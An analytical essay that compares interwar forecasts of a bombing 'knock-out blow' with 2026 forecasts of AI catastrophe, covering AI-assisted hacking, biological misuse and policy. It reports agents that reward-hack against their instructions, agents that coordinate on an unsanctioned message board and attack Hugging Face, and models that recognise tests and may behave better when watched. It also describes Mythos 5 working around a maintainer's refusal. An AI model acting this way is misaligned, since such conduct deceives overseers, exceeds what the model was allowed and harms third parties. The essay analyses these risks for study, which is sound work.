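Companies increasingly run many agents at once, so it matters whether one agent's misbehavior affects the others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests of their code was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test, but 7 percent of agents working alone did so anyway.

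Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of which submissions had passed. In the first round, 133 of 408 agents (33 percent) cheated. They could not have learned to cheat from teammates, because the record was still empty. A further experiment traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When lone agents received the same sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated.

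The first-round increase therefore came from the instructions, not from agents copying one another. The harm was trivial, and the faulty test gave every agent an unusual temptation.

AI agents have misbehaved together in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Redwood Research, which took part in an outside investigation, reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Many of the agents that started looking for a way to cheat had received an impossible task by mistake.

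These results affect how we should multiply the probabilities of the steps. Agents expected to catch each other's misbehavior can fail together if they join in it or all respond to the same sentence in their instructions. A forecaster might miss this by treating each agent as a separate safeguard. The steps in the invented example are also linked, because each depends on whether AI is hard to control.

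### Tests that models recognize

Peacetime maneuvers were useful evidence only if they resembled war. The Red Army's maneuvers near Kiev did not, because they were rehearsed. Tests of AI models have a similar problem, because a model may recognize a test and behave differently during it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) listed this kind of awareness among the preconditions of Carlsmith's argument, and researchers can now measure it.

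A model's suspicions about its situation can skew test results in either direction. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may take risks it would avoid in real use, as soldiers might cross open ground more readily when they know the guns are firing blanks. Järviniemi and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described the results of its actions as fabricated in 89 percent of runs, so its 32 percent attack rate may be too high. But a model that suspects someone is testing its alignment may behave better than usual. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2 percent of runs, while Anthropic's newer models, which attacked far less, mentioned it much more often.

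XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the newer models did better. The two explanations are better training and awareness of the test, and AISI's researchers thought their data could not distinguish between them.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much awareness of a test could matter. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a model is dangerously misaligned. A safe model passes a test 95 percent of the time, and a misaligned one passes 20 percent of the time if it does not recognize the test. After a pass, the chance that the model is misaligned falls to 17 percent. If a misaligned model instead recognizes the test 95 percent of the time and then behaves just like a safe one, the chance falls only to 49 percent. This is the worst case, because a model can detect signs of a test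 without changing its behavior.

Claims that had passed a trial did well in the interwar feature table, but a trial counted only if the claim could have failed it. If a model recognizes an alignment test, passing shows only that it can behave well when tested, which a misaligned model could also do.

Test failures remain informative even when a model's output describes the scenario as simulated. OpenAI found that its models mistook real internal work for a simulation in 0.76 percent of cases. A model that attacks only targets it classifies as simulated could therefore attack real ones by mistake, as Mythos 5 did.

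### An opponent that adapts

The interwar comparison has one serious weakness. A misaligned AI system might study its safeguards for gaps, whereas a bomber did not study the radar network. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread.

German commanders also adapted, switching bombers to night raids and having U-boats attack on the surface. An opponent more capable than the defenders and already running on their computers would be new. Mythos 5 adapted on a small scale when it rewrote its code after the maintainer's refusal. But it was trying to get around one person during one task, and it stopped when it had used up its computing allowance. No AI system is known to have worked around its developer's defenses for months while hiding what it was doing.

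Defenders adapt too. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests, and it has added monitoring. Carlsmith expected serious failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, noting that countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents and have avoided cloning humans. AI developers can also replay an event to find out why it happened, an advantage no air force had. The British could not rerun a successful German raid, but Järviniemi and colleagues could replay the same moment 225 times for each model while varying what it knew.

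But each of these defenses has limits. Training models against the failures that tests reveal may make them better at recognizing tests. A company that accepts a slower or less useful model for safety can lose customers to one that doesn't. And a system with long-term aims might behave well for years after release, until seeking power openly was worth the risk. Proposals to slow AI development are partly meant to give defenders more time.

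Britain's night defenses were not ready for most of the Blitz, and the country survived because each raid did limited damage while scientists and engineers worked to improve them. Douhet had expected bombing so heavy and fast that a country would have no time to adapt. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar of superintelligence, since they think humanity will have no chance to recover from the first failure that matters.

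The failures of 2026 were small enough to learn from, which is some evidence for the critics' more gradual picture, but weaker evidence about systems much more capable than the people testing them. Carlsmith's 2021 estimates implied a 60 percent chance that people would keep control even if misaligned AI had already caused $1 trillion of damage. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would get such a warning from a superintelligence.

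## Forecasts of AI-assisted attack and social breakdown

Some forecasts of AI catastrophe concern people misusing AI rather than AI systems acting by themselves. In these forecasts, someone uses AI to attack computer networks or make a biological weapon, and the damage spreads until society stops functioning. This is the closest modern parallel to the knock-out blow, because both forecasts involve a human attacker who has to get past defenses, and both end with institutions failing.

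By December 2026, criminals and state-backed hackers were using AI agents to break into real organizations. They mostly exploited weaknesses that the victims could have fixed, and no attack had come close to causing a society to collapse. There was much less evidence about biological attacks.

| Step | Cyberattack | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| The capability exists | Observed | Partly tested, with mixed results for novices |
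| Attackers obtain it | Observed, mostly with cheap or older models | Models are widely available, with uneven safeguards |
| The attack gets past defenses | Observed where defenses are poor | Argued only |
| The damage spreads | Outages and break-ins, so far limited | Natural epidemics show that it could |
| Institutions fail | Argued only | Argued only |

### Hacking with AI agents

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks," programs that direct an AI agent through a break-in. Developers wrote these programs for companies that want to test their defenses. Attackers reportedly used the best known, Artex, to break into the European Commission in October.

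These agents need little guidance. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina in which the hacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in. Ninety minutes later, the agent had found and exploited a flaw. Many hackers use older models that anyone can download and whose safeguards are easy to overcome, so keeping the newest models away from hackers only delays the second step.

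The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The agents make so many attempts that defenders can easily spot them, though later versions may be stealthier. The third step has therefore held mainly for attacks on organizations that had neglected known problems.

Better-defended networks may not stay safe for long. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that by December 1 two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, a simulated network with no deliberately planted flaw. This is good evidence that the capability exists, but a test on a simulated network cannot show what a break-in would do to a country.

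The NCSC's own forecasts are hard to score. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the agency's head warned of such a rise on November 3, when experts had not yet seen exploitation grow in line with the number of known flaws. The increase the agency described three weeks later fits the warning, but it had begun in September. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in Britain within two years. This second forecast has a deadline, but it could come true without much damage because it is only about attacks.

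### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders use AI too, mainly to find flaws before attackers do. By November 13, 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws published that year (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Another count gives 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 percent.

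If the share held steady at 1.4 percent, attackers still exploited about twice as many flaws, or about 1,400 of 100,222, compared with about 670 in 2025. Other organizations found smaller increases.

| Source | Published flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | More than doubled | About 1.4 percent throughout, so also more than doubled |
| Cisco Talos | Up 105 percent | Up 37 percent, on a US government list |
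| Google | 5,045 in January, 10,740 in August | 141 in eight months, against 127 in all of 2025 |

The Cisco Talos figures come from Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, and Google's from Greig (2026), in *Google*. Based on Google's count, the number of exploited flaws per month is about 67 percent higher than in 2025. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports Google's figure for this growth as almost 100 percent, probably because it compares different periods. Google's totals are much lower than VulnCheck's, presumably because Google counted only flaws that became public and were exploited within the same period.

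All three sources agree that exploitation rose, and none found that it rose much faster than discovery. In October Microsoft published 1,415 security advisories, up from about 100 per month before June, and attackers had exploited only one of the flaws. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quoted a VulnCheck researcher who thought AI was helping people find flaws more than it was helping them attack. Some of the supposed attack code online is also useless. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that the most common reason VulnCheck's reviewers reject a submission is that it contains no working attack.

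These counts could still be misleading. Attackers have had only weeks to use the flaws published in October, so the share may rise. The number of flaws is also a poor measure of harm, since one flaw in software that thousands of companies use can matter more than a hundred others.

Finding a software flaw helps only if someone fixes it. Glasswing is Anthropic's program for finding flaws with AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck found 217 flaws marked as fixed in the program's public ledger and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. About 4 percent were marked as fixed, though some of the reports were probably recent.

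Publishing a flaw can also help attackers, who use AI to work out from the announcement and the fix how to break into systems whose owners have not installed the fix. Early in 2026, an AI agent used by defenders found a serious flaw in software from BeyondTrust. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days of publication and five more within a week.

The NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defenses aren't yet reliable enough. Its *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) adds that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers do. One likely reason is that an attacker's agent can fail many times with little harm to the attacker, while a defender's agent can cause an outage by shutting down the wrong machine. Johnson reports that the rush to fix flaws found by AI appears to have partly caused outages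 in the United States. Defensive measures did similar harm in the First World War, when British antiaircraft shells hurt Londoners.

The advantage could later shift to defenders. Cisco Talos expects the surge in discovered flaws to level off once AI has worked through old code. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but clears the brush. Both views assume that new flaws appear more slowly than people remove old ones, which is uncertain because AI also writes a lot of new code.

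### The withdrawal of HAWK

In July 2026 defenders caught a serious weakness in HAWK, a method for making digital signatures, before anyone relied on the method. Digital signatures prove who sent a message, and HAWK was a candidate for a US standard designed to withstand quantum computers. Experts had already reviewed it for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

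Cryptographers measure a key's strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, so cutting a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) records that HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack on it. No system had to replace HAWK because nobody had deployed it.

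This was close to the best case for defenders. If banks and web browsers had already been using HAWK, replacing it could have taken years, and an attacker who found the weakness first could have kept it secret. Two years of expert review missed the weakness, which a model found in less than three days. Systems in use today that passed similar reviews may therefore have similar weaknesses.

### What the attacks of 2026 leave untested

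Most hackers want money or information, and many need their victims to keep functioning. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally. But a government at war might want to cause as much disruption as possible, and in peacetime it would have good reason to hide its best methods. As with gas, the fact that nobody has launched such an attack is weak evidence about what one would do.

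The worst case would also be a different kind of attack from those counted so far. Organizations can deal with separate break-ins one at a time, but an attack through shared software could disable thousands of them at once. An accident in July 2024 showed what that might look like, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines canceled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations, but most organizations recovered within days.

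The CrowdStrike accident counts against the claim that many simultaneous failures must bring down a society, much as the Hamburg gas leak counted against the wilder claims about a single gas bomb. But CrowdStrike knew the cause within hours and wanted its customers to recover, whereas an attacker could destroy data and strike again during the repairs.

### Biological misuse

Researchers can't safely test a biological attack from start to finish, but they can test whether AI helps novices with parts of the work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found that novices using AI models were about four times as accurate on written biosecurity-related problems as novices with only the internet.

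Laboratory results are less clear. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The group gave 153 novices tasks resembling part of the work of producing a virus. Of the novices with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet.

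Those percentages represent four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The novices with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models tested are also about a year and a half old, and today's are far more capable, so the trial is better evidence that practical work was a bottleneck in 2025 than that it still is.

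Physical obstacles to a biological attack include getting materials, learning to handle them, making enough of the agent and spreading it effectively. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the 1990s, but its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone, and it turned to nerve gas. AI advice might make up for a lack of experience, but it cannot supply materials, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can refuse suspicious orders. Automated laboratories could reduce the practical skill required, so they need safeguards too.

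Contagious disease has a more serious worst case than bombing because an infection spreads without further help from the attacker, while bombers had to return to do more damage. If each patient infects two others, a single case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection. But if vaccines, treatment or distancing bring that number below one on average, the outbreak shrinks. The size of the catastrophe therefore depends heavily on how quickly people detect the disease and respond, and a forecast that leaves out their response repeats the Air Staff's mistake about casualties per ton.

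### Whether societies are fragile

Writers often assume, without giving evidence, that a severe attack would cause panic. In the Berggruen Institute's *To Understand the Future of Cyber Power*, Matthew Dallek, who has written about American civil defense, compares cyberwar with airpower. He acknowledges that early fears of aircraft exceeded what aircraft could do, and thinks it very unlikely that any single technology will decide future wars. Yet he also writes that cyberwarfare can cause "mass panic," the effect British officials wrongly expected from bombing. He predicts that cyberwar will match the fantasies about it "at some point in the future," but he gives no date, so the prediction can't be proved wrong.

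Most civilians under bombing kept working and obeying the authorities, so anyone who forecasts panic now should explain why people would behave differently. For disease, the COVID-19 pandemic is a more relevant case. The World Health Organization estimated that it caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Many hospitals were overwhelmed and schools closed for months, but in most countries food, electricity and government continued.

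These cases do not show that a society can survive any amount of damage. The pandemic killed about 0.2 percent of the world's population in those two years, and even in Hamburg, bombing killed only a few percent of the people. Nobody has seen a modern country lose a third of its population, or a large one go without electricity for months.

The reasons people coped with bombing may not apply either. Londoners could sleep outside the city, and bombed towns could get food and repair crews from elsewhere. In a national blackout, people would have nowhere better to go, and they might lose the telephones and payment systems they needed to organize help. In a very deadly epidemic, essential services could fail even without panic, because power station workers and truck drivers might reasonably stay home if going to work could kill them.

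There must be some level of damage at which institutions fail, but the bombing record shows that it was much higher than interwar officials believed. Anyone who forecasts social collapse from AI misuse therefore has to show how an attacker could cause that much damage, which is harder than showing that attackers can break in or that people would be afraid.

### The case for resilience, and the objection about speed

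In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society should prepare mainly by becoming more resilient, so that it can absorb harm and recover. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society profoundly but gradually. Inventors have to turn a new method into useful products, and organizations then have to change how they work. Factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electricity because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades too.

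They also doubt that developers can prevent misuse by controlling what models will do. When someone asks a model to write a business email, the request usually doesn't reveal whether that person is a swindler. They therefore want to rely mostly on defenses at the point of attack, such as email filters and well-maintained software. They warn that drastic restrictions meant for uncontrollable superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

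Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the case in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and powerful models to remain widely available, but they still think the speed of human and organizational change will limit the effects. They call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and alignment only one part of what is needed. They were announcing a new research organization that will work on resilience, so they had an interest in calling it neglected. The NCSC's findings still support them, because hackers were using already widely available models and better-maintained systems would have stopped nearly all the attacks.

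Critics say that this view underrates speed. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, which forecasts rapid AI progress, argued that many professionals had taken up chatbots without waiting for their institutions to adapt. They also thought that AI could speed up its own development before most of the economy had adopted it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, says that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may explain its popularity, but it isn't evidence against the argument. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor responded to some common misunderstandings, explaining that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

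The objection about speed is strongest for misuse. Hospitals and power companies adopt AI slowly because mistakes can do serious harm and regulators demand proof of safety, but criminals face neither limit. Slow adoption could therefore hold back defenders more than attackers. Kapoor and his coauthors also say that AI is improving much faster on tasks with easily checked results than on open-ended ones. Breaking into a computer is easy to check, because the agent either gets in or it doesn't, so by their reasoning AI should get better at hacking quickly. Keeping a country from recovering is much more open-ended, since millions of people would be trying to repair the damage.

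Faster attacks make resilience more urgent but leave less time to build it. If attacks grow worse in stages, organizations can fix their weaknesses after each one, as some did in 2026. If the first serious attack is overwhelming, only the defenses already in place will help.

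## What to do before a forecast can be tested

Governments usually have to prepare for a danger before anyone can test the forecast of it. In the 1930s British ministers feared a knock-out blow from the air that never came. Their fear led them to build fighter defenses and shelters that saved many lives, but also to clear sick people out of hospitals for casualties who did not arrive. It probably also made them readier to give way to Hitler over Czechoslovakia. The best preparations were useful in almost any air war, while the worst made sense only if the forecast was right in detail. The same distinction helps in judging current proposals for AI.

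### Empty beds and crowded rest centers

Just before the war, officials estimated that after four weeks of bombing more than 400,000 air raid casualties might be in the hospital at once. In February, the minister of health had told the UK Parliament (1939) that England and Wales had about 371,500 hospital beds in total, excluding those in mental hospitals. *Hospitals in Demand*, a chapter of Titmuss's official history, reports that in September 1940, the worst month of continuous bombing, the number of casualties in the hospital averaged 7,100 and never rose above 7,380.

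The government had aimed for 300,000 beds for these casualties, and from October 1940 to March 1941 at least 70,000 stood empty at any time. Some of that reserve was sensible, because nobody knew which city the Germans would bomb next or whether they would invade. But other patients suffered for it. When war broke out, hospitals cleared about 140,000 beds, and for months hardly any air raid casualties came to fill them. Titmuss wrote in *Hospitals in Transition* that this caused distress to the sick, the old, the young and mothers.

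The government made matters worse by paying for reserved casualty beds but leaving hospitals to find most of the money for ordinary patients, which gave charitable hospitals a financial reason to keep beds empty. London's public hospitals had to take everyone who needed care, and by December 1940 they were dangerously overcrowded.

The burial plans did less harm. Titmuss records in *The Expected Consequences* that the Ministry of Health issued a million burial forms to local authorities in April 1939. The Home Office expected to use mass graves, because coffins would have required 20 million square feet of timber a month. There were far too many forms, but they cost little and didn't divert resources from anyone who needed them.

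People who lost their homes got much less attention. Officials expected them to spend a few hours in a rest center and then make their own arrangements. For nearly five months of the war the Treasury refused to lend blankets to the centers, and some officials feared blankets would tempt people to stay. Nineteen days after the first heavy raid on London, 25,000 people were living in the centers, according to Titmuss in *The Challenge of London's Homeless*. In one school in Stepney, 200 to 300 people shared ten pails and coal scuttles as lavatories.

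Titmuss found much anger but no signs of panic. Ministers went to see the centers, and he thought the situation might have got out of hand if they had tried to silence the protests instead. When the government offered transport out of Silvertown, a badly bombed district beside the docks, only about 2,900 people took it. Officials had neglected homelessness partly because they were fixated on panic, and partly because local and national government had quarreled over who should pay for people bombed out of another district.

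### What the preparations achieved

The hospital plan did some lasting good. By mid-1940 the government had supplied more than 100,000 new beds, set up about 2,000 first aid posts, and begun organizing special centers for burns, fractures and head injuries. In its first eight months the scheme treated about 82,000 sick soldiers, whom the air raid planners had not had in mind.

Fighter defense was the most valuable result. Fear of the bomber persuaded ministers to pay for radar while it was still experimental. In December 1937 Thomas Inskip, the minister who coordinated defense, proposed spending relatively more on fighters and less on heavy bombers, because the RAF first had to keep Germany from winning quickly and because fighters were cheaper. The Air Staff had concluded from the same forecast that Britain needed more bombers to strike back with.

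Other measures had mixed results. By the outbreak of war the government had distributed about 1.5 million Anderson shelters, which were small steel structures for back gardens. It evacuated a similar number of people from the cities in the first days of September 1939, but most of the mothers and many of the children had gone home by January, months before the bombing began. The Auxiliary Fire Service, which started recruiting in 1938, gave the cities far more firefighters than they had in peacetime. But Britain had some 1,600 separate fire brigades, often with incompatible equipment, and the government merged them only in August 1941, after the Blitz.

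### Fear of bombing and the Munich agreement

In September 1938, at Munich, Britain and France agreed to let Germany take the border regions of Czechoslovakia. Three years later Churchill told Portal that the Air Staff's exaggerated picture of bombing had "played a definite part in the desertion of Czecho-Slovakia" (Biddle 2002, *Rhetoric and Reality in Air Warfare*). Churchill was arguing with Portal over a plan for 4,000 heavy bombers at the time, and he overstated his case. He wrote that the government had provided 750,000 beds for air raid casualties, two and a half times the target that Titmuss gives.

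Better evidence comes from the crisis itself. On September 24 the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, told his cabinet that he had just flown up the Thames and imagined a German bomber on the same course. He had asked himself what protection the government could give the thousands of homes below. The historian Uri Bialer argued in *The Shadow of the Bomber* (1980) that this kind of fear was central to British policy.

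Other historians put more weight on Chamberlain's own beliefs. R.A.C. Parker argued in *Chamberlain and Appeasement* (1993) that Chamberlain had real alternatives and chose conciliation because he expected it to work. Ministers were also cautious because their military advisers said that Britain could not stop Germany from overrunning Czechoslovakia, and because Canada, Australia and South Africa did not want to fight over it.

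Britain's decision to go to war a year later also counts against fear of bombing as the main cause of the Munich agreement. The Air Staff expected slightly more bombs a day in 1939 than it had in 1937, and the government declared war anyway. By then Britain had more modern fighters and a working radar chain, so ministers may have felt safer even though the forecast was no less severe. Hitler had also broken the agreement by occupying Prague. Fear of bombing was probably one of several reasons for the agreement, and it gave people who already wanted a deal a strong argument for one.

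An exaggerated forecast of German bombing may have contributed to Britain's decision to sign the Munich Agreement in September 1938, a precaution that did great harm. That same month, General Hellmuth Felmy, who was planning air operations against Britain, reported that the German air force could not win such a war with the aircraft it had. The agreement gave Britain another year to build its defenses, but it also led to Germany's capture of Czech tanks and arms factories, which it used against France in 1940. Historians still disagree about which side gained more from the delay.

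### Precautions that make a warning look false

A forecast is self-defeating if it leads people to take precautions that prevent the harm. The sociologist Robert Merton called this a suicidal prophecy. The forecaster may then look foolish even though the forecast was useful, but a forecaster who was simply wrong can also claim that precautions prevented the harm.

British casualty figures can be used to check the claim that a forecast only looks wrong because precautions worked. Planners had expected 50 casualties per ton of bombs, and night raids on London caused about 16. Shelters and evacuation would have had to prevent 68 percent of casualties to explain the whole gap. If they prevented half, the rate without them would have been about 32 per ton, and the planners' figure would still have been more than 50 percent too high.

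Damage to houses provides a rough comparison, because nobody could evacuate or shelter them. The planners underestimated this damage per ton of bombs, so they had not exaggerated the bombs' power in general. This fits the view that precautions saved many people, though the planners had also taken their casualty rate from a few unusually bad raids.

A better check is to compare places that took different precautions. Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that would misread the new date. Very little went wrong, but countries that had spent much less also had few serious failures, which suggests that part of the spending was unnecessary.

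The same problem will come up with AI. Since the Mythos 5 attack, the UK AI Security Institute has kept models offline by default in its hacking tests. If those tests cause fewer such incidents next year, the drop will not show that the models have become safer. To find out whether they have, the institute would have to compare old and new models under the same conditions.

### Measures that do not need the whole forecast

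The British preparations differed in how much of the forecast had to be true before they were worth having.

| Measure | When it would help | What it leaves if the forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radar and fighters | Enemy bombers come in any number | A defense against smaller raids |
| More firefighters | Large fires break out for any reason | Protection against ordinary fires |
| Better-equipped hospitals | Many people are hurt or ill | Better care |
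| Clearing 140,000 beds at once | Huge numbers of casualties arrive within days | Patients without care |
| 17,000 troops to control crowds | Civilians panic | Soldiers kept from other work |
| The Munich agreement | Bombing would be ruinous, and delay helps Britain more than Germany | A stronger Germany |

Timing also affects how much disruption a precaution causes. In the summer of 1940 the Ministry of Health planned to take over boarding schools and hotels with room for another 60,000 to 70,000 beds, but only in an emergency such as an invasion. It stored basic equipment for the first of these buildings. The plan would displace nobody until the danger arrived. Such a plan depends on some warning, and a knock-out blow on the first day of the war might have come too fast for it.

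### When a small chance justifies a precaution

Even an unlikely disaster can justify a precaution if the loss would be large enough. Suppose the disaster has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, and a precaution that costs *C* reduces that probability by a fraction *r*. On average, the precaution is worth taking if *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster would cost $100 trillion, a little less than a year of the world's economic output. A $10 billion testing program would reduce the chance of disaster by a tenth, and a $1 trillion general pause in AI development would halve it.

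| Chance of disaster without the measure | Expected saving from testing | Expected saving from a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 trillion | $5 trillion |
| 1% | $100 billion | $500 billion |
| 0.1% | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| 0.001% | $100 million | $500 million |

Testing is worth doing if the chance of disaster is above 0.1 percent, but a pause is worth it only above 2 percent. Carlsmith's low and high guesses for the chance of losing control were about 1 percent and 40 percent. On these numbers, someone who accepts either guess should support testing, but only someone who accepts the high one should support a pause.

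The case for acting early is strongest when the harm is irreversible. After a disaster that society can survive, people learn how likely it was and can pay for protection against the next one, as Britain did when it improved its night defenses during the Blitz. If society can't recover from the first disaster, people have to decide beforehand whether to pay for protection. In that case the $100 trillion figure is also too low, because the loss continues in every later year.

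The reasoning fails when the probability is almost arbitrary. Nobody can tell from evidence whether an unprecedented event has a chance of one in a thousand or one in a billion, and a large enough loss would justify acting on either. Someone who imagines a loss a million times greater can justify the testing program at any chance above one in a billion. Someone else can justify banning it by imagining an equally large loss that testing might cause.

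The measure's effect may also be a guess. If a pause by careful companies let careless ones take the lead and raised the chance of disaster from 1 percent to 1.1 percent, the pause would add $100 billion to the expected loss, on top of its own cost. As Munich showed, a precaution against one danger can make another worse.

Researchers have already observed the early steps of the argument for AI risk, though not the last ones, so the risk is not pure invention. If a cheap measure is worthwhile across the whole range of informed estimates, that result is therefore fairly reliable. The calculation is unreliable for an expensive measure that is worthwhile at a 3 percent risk but not at 1 percent, because nobody can measure the chance that finely.

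### Outside testing, incident reports and thresholds

In late November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed a US law on the most advanced models, known as frontier models, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The proposal has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI's improvement of itself, and wider measures to pace development. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders called the same day for shared limits on AI's abilities, under which companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

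| Measure | What it depends on | What it would help to test |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Models behave in tests as they do in real use | Whether models are misaligned and safeguards catch it |
| Incident reporting | Companies notice serious failures and report them | How often safeguards fail in practice |
| Capability thresholds | Tests find a dangerous ability before it does harm | How close models are to the abilities the warnings assume |
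| Waiting period before a new model helps build the next | AI is a main cause of faster AI research, and people use the time well | How much research slows without the newest model |
| General pause | The danger is near, and competitors stop too | Whether competitors would stop |

Outside testing would help against misuse, misalignment and ordinary faults, so the case for it depends little on any one forecast. Bomber Command learned how badly its crews were missing their targets only when an outsider compared their reports with photographs. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei wants companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally. The evaluators he wants embedded in companies would have access similar to an employee's and would see more than outsiders do now,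 though a company could still limit what they publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's evidence.

Incident reporting takes little effort, but a company can report only what it notices. Anthropic took seven months to find a break-in by one of its models. Amodei also welcomed steps by the White House to set up an incident hotline with China. The hotline will be useful only if each government tells the other about its own embarrassing failures.

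Capability thresholds resemble Britain's plan to turn hotels into hospitals, because most of the burden comes only if the danger appears. They need a clear rule about what happens once they are met. Anthropic said in November that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research, and a few weeks later it announced a two-week wait. A threshold also fails if a model does worse in tests than it could in use, or if nobody can agree on what would prove a safeguard adequate.

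David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," meaning rules that large companies can afford but startups cannot. He pointed to the many small custom models that businesses use. His objection is reasonable for a startup training its first frontier model, since audits cost money whatever a company's size. It is weaker for small custom models, because Amodei's proposals concern frontier models. But exempting small models leaves some risk unaddressed, since hackers already use older models that anyone can download.

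### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei has proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

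The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposed that six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control. Waiting 14 days for each generation would delay that by 84 days. By the same arithmetic, the proposed law would delay it by 360 to 540 days, if no other progress happened during the waits. Britain used the year after Munich to finish much of its radar chain, so a delay of that length could matter, but only if people already know what to build.

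Some of what Anthropic did with its extra time will be useful whatever happens. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number is weak evidence of how serious the issues were, but better security also protects against ordinary thieves. The newspaper interpreted the gap between 14 days and 60 days as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors.

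A longer wait could also improve the evidence. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. If research slowed sharply whenever the newest model was off limits, that would support the guess, but two weeks is probably too short to detect such a slowdown.

Critics also question whether the companies should be in charge. Responding to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Anthropic's stake in the race is a reason to want binding rules and independent evaluators, which Amodei now proposes too. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz supports the legislation but doubts its premise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he reads Amodei as believing that careful work and moderate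 caution can make the risks acceptable, and he thinks Anthropic's standards are still woefully inadequate.

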